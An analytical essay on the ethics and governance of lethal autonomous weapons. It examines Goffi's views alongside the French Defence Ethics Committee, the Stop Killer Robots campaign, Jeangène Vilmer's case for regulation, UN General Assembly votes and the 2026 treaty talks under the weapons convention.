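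The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) starts from a premise very like Goffi's. The committee says that an "autonomous" system does not define its own rules, and that people write them into its software, including any rules that let the system disregard others. The committee also shares his dislike of describing machines in human terms. Yet it rejects fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command.

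Even if people always write the rules, the chain of command can break. The programmer who allowed a weapon to change its rules is not the officer in charge of the operation, and that officer may no longer know what the weapon will treat as a target or be able to call it off. Someone is still responsible for building and deploying the weapon, but nobody is in command of it. Goffi's argument that there are people behind every robot does not address this loss of command, and I think the committee is right to treat it as a separate objection.

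The committee would permit what it calls partially autonomous lethal weapons, on conditions. Commanders must set the target, area, time limits and rules of engagement for each mission, and only they may change the targets. Above all, the state should formally define the responsibilities of everyone involved in design, development, qualification and use, a division of duties that Goffi's account lacks.

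The French refusal covers only systems that can change their own operating rules, which is how the committee defines "lethal autonomous weapon." The committee permits weapons that a commander has assigned to identify and engage targets within set limits. Some of these would count as autonomous weapons under the usual definition.

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, suggests that having a human decision-maker may do little to settle who is responsible. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the strike killed about 120 children during a campaign in which Maven, a Palantir targeting system, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, or about one every minute and a half. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no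 evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose AI model Maven reportedly used, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

If so, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Sparrow's gap should not arise. Yet by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings, and the public did not know who was answerable for the strike. The French committee's rules would not have helped, because its opinion expressly excludes software that only supports human decisions.

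## Whether to ban the weapons, and by whose ethics

The French committee would accept some of these weapons if the state spelled out everyone's duties. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thinks no division of duties is good enough and wants a pre-emptive ban. In its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), the campaign counted over 270 member organisations in more than 70 countries. It also warned that armies in Gaza and Ukraine were reportedly using weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy", so there may be little time left for a pre-emptive ban.

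### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that letting a machine decide that someone will die violates human dignity, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Christof Heyns, Philip Alston's successor as UN special rapporteur, wrote in an April 2013 report that it might be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even with proof that the machines would save lives on average.

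Human Rights Watch ranked moral objections above all others in a 2018 statement to the Geneva talks, citing the "revulsion" that the weapons cause. AI experts had just threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean research institute, over its work with an arms manufacturer, and thousands of Google employees had objected to a military AI project. Human Rights Watch connected this revulsion to the law through the Martens Clause, which diplomats adopted in 1899 to protect people in situations that no treaty covers yet. The clause appeals to "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

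The campaign's other main arguments depend more on how the weapons would work in practice. A soldier may not shoot an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but may shoot a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Critics doubt that a machine could tell these cases apart. They also fear a responsibility gap, and they expect wars to become more frequent when governments can start them without risking their own soldiers. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, imagined governments sending robots to fight without a vote in parliament.

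The argument from dignity is the best foundation for a permanent ban because better engineering cannot overcome it, but it is also the vaguest of these arguments. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a French scholar of the ethics of war, complains in *Terminator Ethics* (2015) that its supporters neither define dignity nor explain how a machine violates it. He says that when he challenged Robert Sparrow at a conference in 2014, Sparrow had to conclude that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki respected their victims' dignity more than any strike by an autonomous weapon would, because the bombers had pilots. That conclusion is embarrassing, but it doesn't refute the argument, because someone can believe both that a machine wrongs the person it kills in a special way and that destroying a city is far worse.

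Public revulsion is weaker evidence than Human Rights Watch suggests. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a 2013 poll that most Americans firmly opposed lethal robots, with members of the military among the most opposed. But Carpenter had asked about *totally* autonomous robots, and Jeangène Vilmer pointed out that PAX left out that word when it cited the result. The poll also covered only Americans, so it is weak evidence of the public conscience elsewhere.

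### What Goffi said about drones

No known statement by Goffi addresses the campaign, a ban or a moratorium. Heyns's report recommended national moratoria until states agreed on an international framework, though it is sometimes cited, including in *Terminator Ethics*, as a call for a ban. If Heyns consulted Goffi as an expert, that would show only that Heyns valued his knowledge. Goffi's silence is not evidence of opposition either, particularly since he was a serving officer for most of those years.

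The closest available source is a 2016 interview with E-International Relations, in which Goffi discussed several of the campaign's concerns in relation to drones. He was sceptical that drones make war more likely. He said that crossbows, muskets, tanks and fighter jets also made fighting easier, and that a state that wants a war will wage one with whatever it has. He called war a matter of "cost-benefit calculus".

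That premise counts against his argument. If governments weigh expected losses against benefits, a weapon that reduces the losses should tip some close decisions towards war, even if it makes no difference to a government already determined to fight. Goffi was also less doubtful in 2013, when he wrote that distance might make governments quicker to use force. Most states seem to share the worry. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a UN committee adopted a resolution in November 2025 that includes "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among the risks.

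His doubt is harder to defend for autonomous weapons than for drones. Every Reaper needs a crew, so the supply of trained people limits how many a country can fly at once. Weapons that need no crew would weaken that limit, and a government could start a larger campaign before anyone at home noticed the burden.

Goffi also called the soldier's duty of "supreme sacrifice" a myth, built up over centuries to persuade people to die for a god, a king or a nation. He thought that people in France could no longer be persuaded to die for the nation, and that sacrifice made little sense against terrorist groups, against whom he considered drones operated by civilians "valuable tools". He said that armies still admire the Greek hoplite, who fought hand to hand, and that this stops them from thinking clearly about new kinds of conflict. Removing soldiers from danger makes courage unnecessary and takes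 away part of their self-image.

Even if the duty of sacrifice is a myth, whether soldiers should keep it is still an open question. A constructivist like Goffi should grant that a belief in courage may restrain soldiers as well as send them to their deaths. But autonomous weapons would change little about the risks soldiers take, because a drone's crew already faces almost no physical danger. Autonomy would instead remove the experience of deciding to kill, which Goffi did not discuss. The campaign's case does not depend on soldiers risking their lives, so a reader could accept everything he said about sacrifice and still support a ban.

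Goffi's remarks on secrecy help the campaign more. He said that drones are less visible than troops on the ground, which lets a government avoid scrutiny, feel less accountable and sideline its own people. This probably applies even more strongly to autonomous weapons, since fewer operators could later talk to a journalist or a court. His point about secrecy also undermines his doubt about the threshold for war, because voters cannot object to a military operation they do not know about, and their objections are one of the drawbacks a democratic government has to consider.

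### Law against ethics

When asked whether the American drone programme was ethical, Goffi answered that it depends on one's perspective and is therefore "highly subjective". He said the people under the drones can legitimately call them unethical, because they have no chance to prepare for combat, while the people who use them can call them ethical, because drones protect American security and interests. He added that drones are no less ethical than roadside bombs or suicide attacks.

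A country's interests explain why it uses a weapon, but they do not justify using it on anybody, so the two sides are not really giving rival moral verdicts. Even where people's moral views do depend on which side they are on, one of them may be wrong. And if the argument worked, it would work against any moral judgment in war, including Goffi's own view that an order does not excuse a soldier.

Goffi proposed setting ethics aside and assessing drones by international law, which he considered objective. Yet at the start of the same interview he said that new technologies and new kinds of fighters had slowly made international law obsolete, and he called the law of armed conflict the "perfect illustration". He thought this was why ethics was becoming more important, since people turn to informal moral norms when they cannot rely on formal legal ones.

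The two statements are compatible, since a law can be objective, in the sense that anyone can look it up and apply it to both sides, and still be out of date. But together they leave Goffi without a way to judge a new weapon. Where the law no longer fits, he has to turn to ethics, and he has said that the ethical answer differs for each side. This is a serious problem for autonomous weapons, because people disagree about whether existing law is enough. It matters less for drones, since existing law already covers a pilot who fires a missile from far away.

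In *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022), Jeangène Vilmer describes distinction, proportionality and the rule against needless suffering as ethical principles that states have written into law. On that basis, states banned exploding bullets, chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions while allowing other arms. If he is right, the law is a set of ethical principles that enough states have agreed on, and Goffi cannot so neatly prefer law to ethics. This view would suit a constructivist such as Goffi, who could drop the claim that the law is objective and say instead that it is useful because opposing sides have accepted it.

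In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, still applies to these weapons, but they did not settle whether it needs new rules.

### Cosm-ethics and cultural diversity

In his later work, Goffi focuses more on how people use ethical language and whose values it expresses. He criticized "cosm-ethics", or ethics as decoration, in two essays for the Institut Sapiens, one on what ethics is not and the other on what it is. According to a wiki biography, he wants ethics to be a continuing practice that examines institutional power.

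Goffi is not known to have applied the word to weapons, but it fits some official statements about them. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that weapons systems would "always—always—be under human control". Jeangène Vilmer noted that the British government thought this control could be exercised through programming. An unsupervised weapon could then still count as under human control. Goffi predicted, also in 2013, that robots would long remain under human control, and his prediction is open to the same criticism.

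The campaign's phrase "meaningful human control" could become cosmetic too, but its supporters have at least tried to give it content. They say that an operator must consider the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, and that someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not exercise such control. People still argue about the phrase's limits, but it is more than cosmetic because it rules out particular ways of using a weapon.

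Goffi's other theme is cultural diversity. In a 2022 article in *Misión Jurídica* he proposes a "multicultural governance" of AI, and in the title of his 2023 chapter he asks what "African 'AI ethics'" Africa should have. According to the biography, he opposes treating Western ethics as universal and wants to draw on other traditions, such as African Ubuntu, which understands a person through relationships with others. People from different traditions would examine ideas such as autonomy, justice and responsibility together, rather than just adding a few foreign examples, with the aim of "ethical pluralism without relativism". If that summary is accurate, Goffi has moved away from his 2016 view that a verdict depends on one's side, because a pluralist can recognise several sound ways of reasoning about a weapon and still reject some conclusions.

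This might affect the case for a ban, though one has to infer how. The Martens Clause refers to "the public conscience" as if there were only one. Its original text also refers to usages "established between civilized nations", and the diplomats who wrote it in 1899 did not count most of Africa and Asia as civilized. A pluralist would ask whose conscience counts now, and also whose conception of dignity, since some philosophers base dignity on Kant's idea of the rational individual. But people whose ethics start from relationships might also object to killing by machine, perhaps because nobody on the other side acknowledges the person who dies. So people with different ethics could still agree on a ban for different reasons.

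### How states have voted

Votes in the UN General Assembly are a rough test of whether moral diversity prevents agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that 152 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023. The second passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)* records that Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The abstaining states included China, India, Iran, Israel, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states.

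The third resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Support remained high in October 2026, when Stop Killer Robots reported the latest count in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

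It is hard to find a cultural division in these votes. Israel, North Korea and the United States hardly share a moral tradition, and neither do Poland, China and Saudi Arabia, which all abstained in 2025. Security interests explain the votes better. Several opponents are major military powers or their allies, and many of the European states that abstained in 2024 are near Russia and may want every weapon that could help deter it.

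The majorities are large partly because the resolutions call for little. Human Rights Watch reported that the 2024 text provided only for informal consultations in New York, because the United States and a few others strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A state can vote for more talks while holding almost any view on the morality of the weapons. Governments also do not necessarily speak for the cultures Goffi has in mind, and a country with several traditions has only one vote.

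Another vote on the same day in 2025 suggests that support falls when a demand is more specific. A resolution calling for human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, received only 118 votes in favor, with 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents included six countries with nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France had neither opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons nor abstained on it. Governments appear to be more divided over their own arsenals than over ethics, so although Goffi's pluralism is reasonable, ethical disagreement is probably the smaller obstacle to a treaty.

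### Regulation instead of prohibition

Jeangène Vilmer does not think states should ban the weapons, even if they can agree to. He accepts that a pre-emptive ban has a precedent, the 1995 prohibition of blinding lasers, but rejects the campaign's comparison with anti-personnel mines. Mines had killed huge numbers of civilians before states banned them, whereas nobody had seen an autonomous weapon at work when he wrote in 2014. He also thinks the need for caution supports both sides, because the machines might spare civilians, and banning them could then lead to more deaths. States might ignore a ban, and it could hold back useful civilian technology.

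He would deploy a machine only if it passed what George Lucas calls the "Arkin test", by showing that it respects the laws of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. He then proposes several safeguards:

- The weapons should attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks or anti-aircraft batteries, so that they never have to decide whether an ambulance has become a legitimate target.
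- Armies should use them only where civilians are rare, mainly under water, at sea, in the air or in space.
- The machine should stop and consult its commander when in doubt, although he admits that an enemy could exploit this by creating confusing situations.
- A human should keep the power to call off an attack.

These limits are sensible and answer much of the argument about distinction. A tank beside a school is still a problem, so he relies on controlling where the weapons go. His confidence that armies will respect such limits is less convincing. He says weapons unable to obey the law "would simply never enter into service", because states must review new weapons and have no interest in killing too many civilians. His own example of mines counts against this, since armies used them for decades. He also expected autonomous weapons to be of little use in cities, but if the campaign is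 right about Gaza, armies are already using considerable autonomy in one of the most densely populated places in the world.

Jeangène Vilmer's position is closer to the campaign's than the word "ban" suggests. Human Rights Watch said in 2018 that a requirement for truly meaningful human control and a prohibition are "two sides of the same coin". A treaty that made his safeguards compulsory would outlaw the machines the campaign fears most, those that hunt people in towns, but allow one that attacks warships far from shore. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also called for a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations. Jeangène Vilmer and the campaign still disagree mainly about whether such limits should bind states by treaty or be left to their own judgment, and about how to account for the dignity of the enemy sailors a permitted machine could kill.

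### Where the treaty talks stand

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating based on this draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to over 70 a year later. The experts agreed on a text in September 2026, but according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the campaign accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

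Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

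Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but it is the most detailed one of the wording. On Thursday delegates were still disputing whether the text should say "negotiate" or "consider and formulate". By Friday afternoon they were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen proposed negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

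Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she conceded that it could be viewed less favorably. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by 2026. The new mandate does not rule one out, but Russia and the United States can still veto it.

Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. Supporters of the mine ban did this in 1997, without Russia, China or the United States. Their treaty stigmatised mines even among states that never joined, but Poland and the Baltic states have left it since Russia invaded Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main developers refused to join would face the same difficulty from the start. It could still make the weapons harder to sell and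 give US allies a reason to refuse to join operations that use them.
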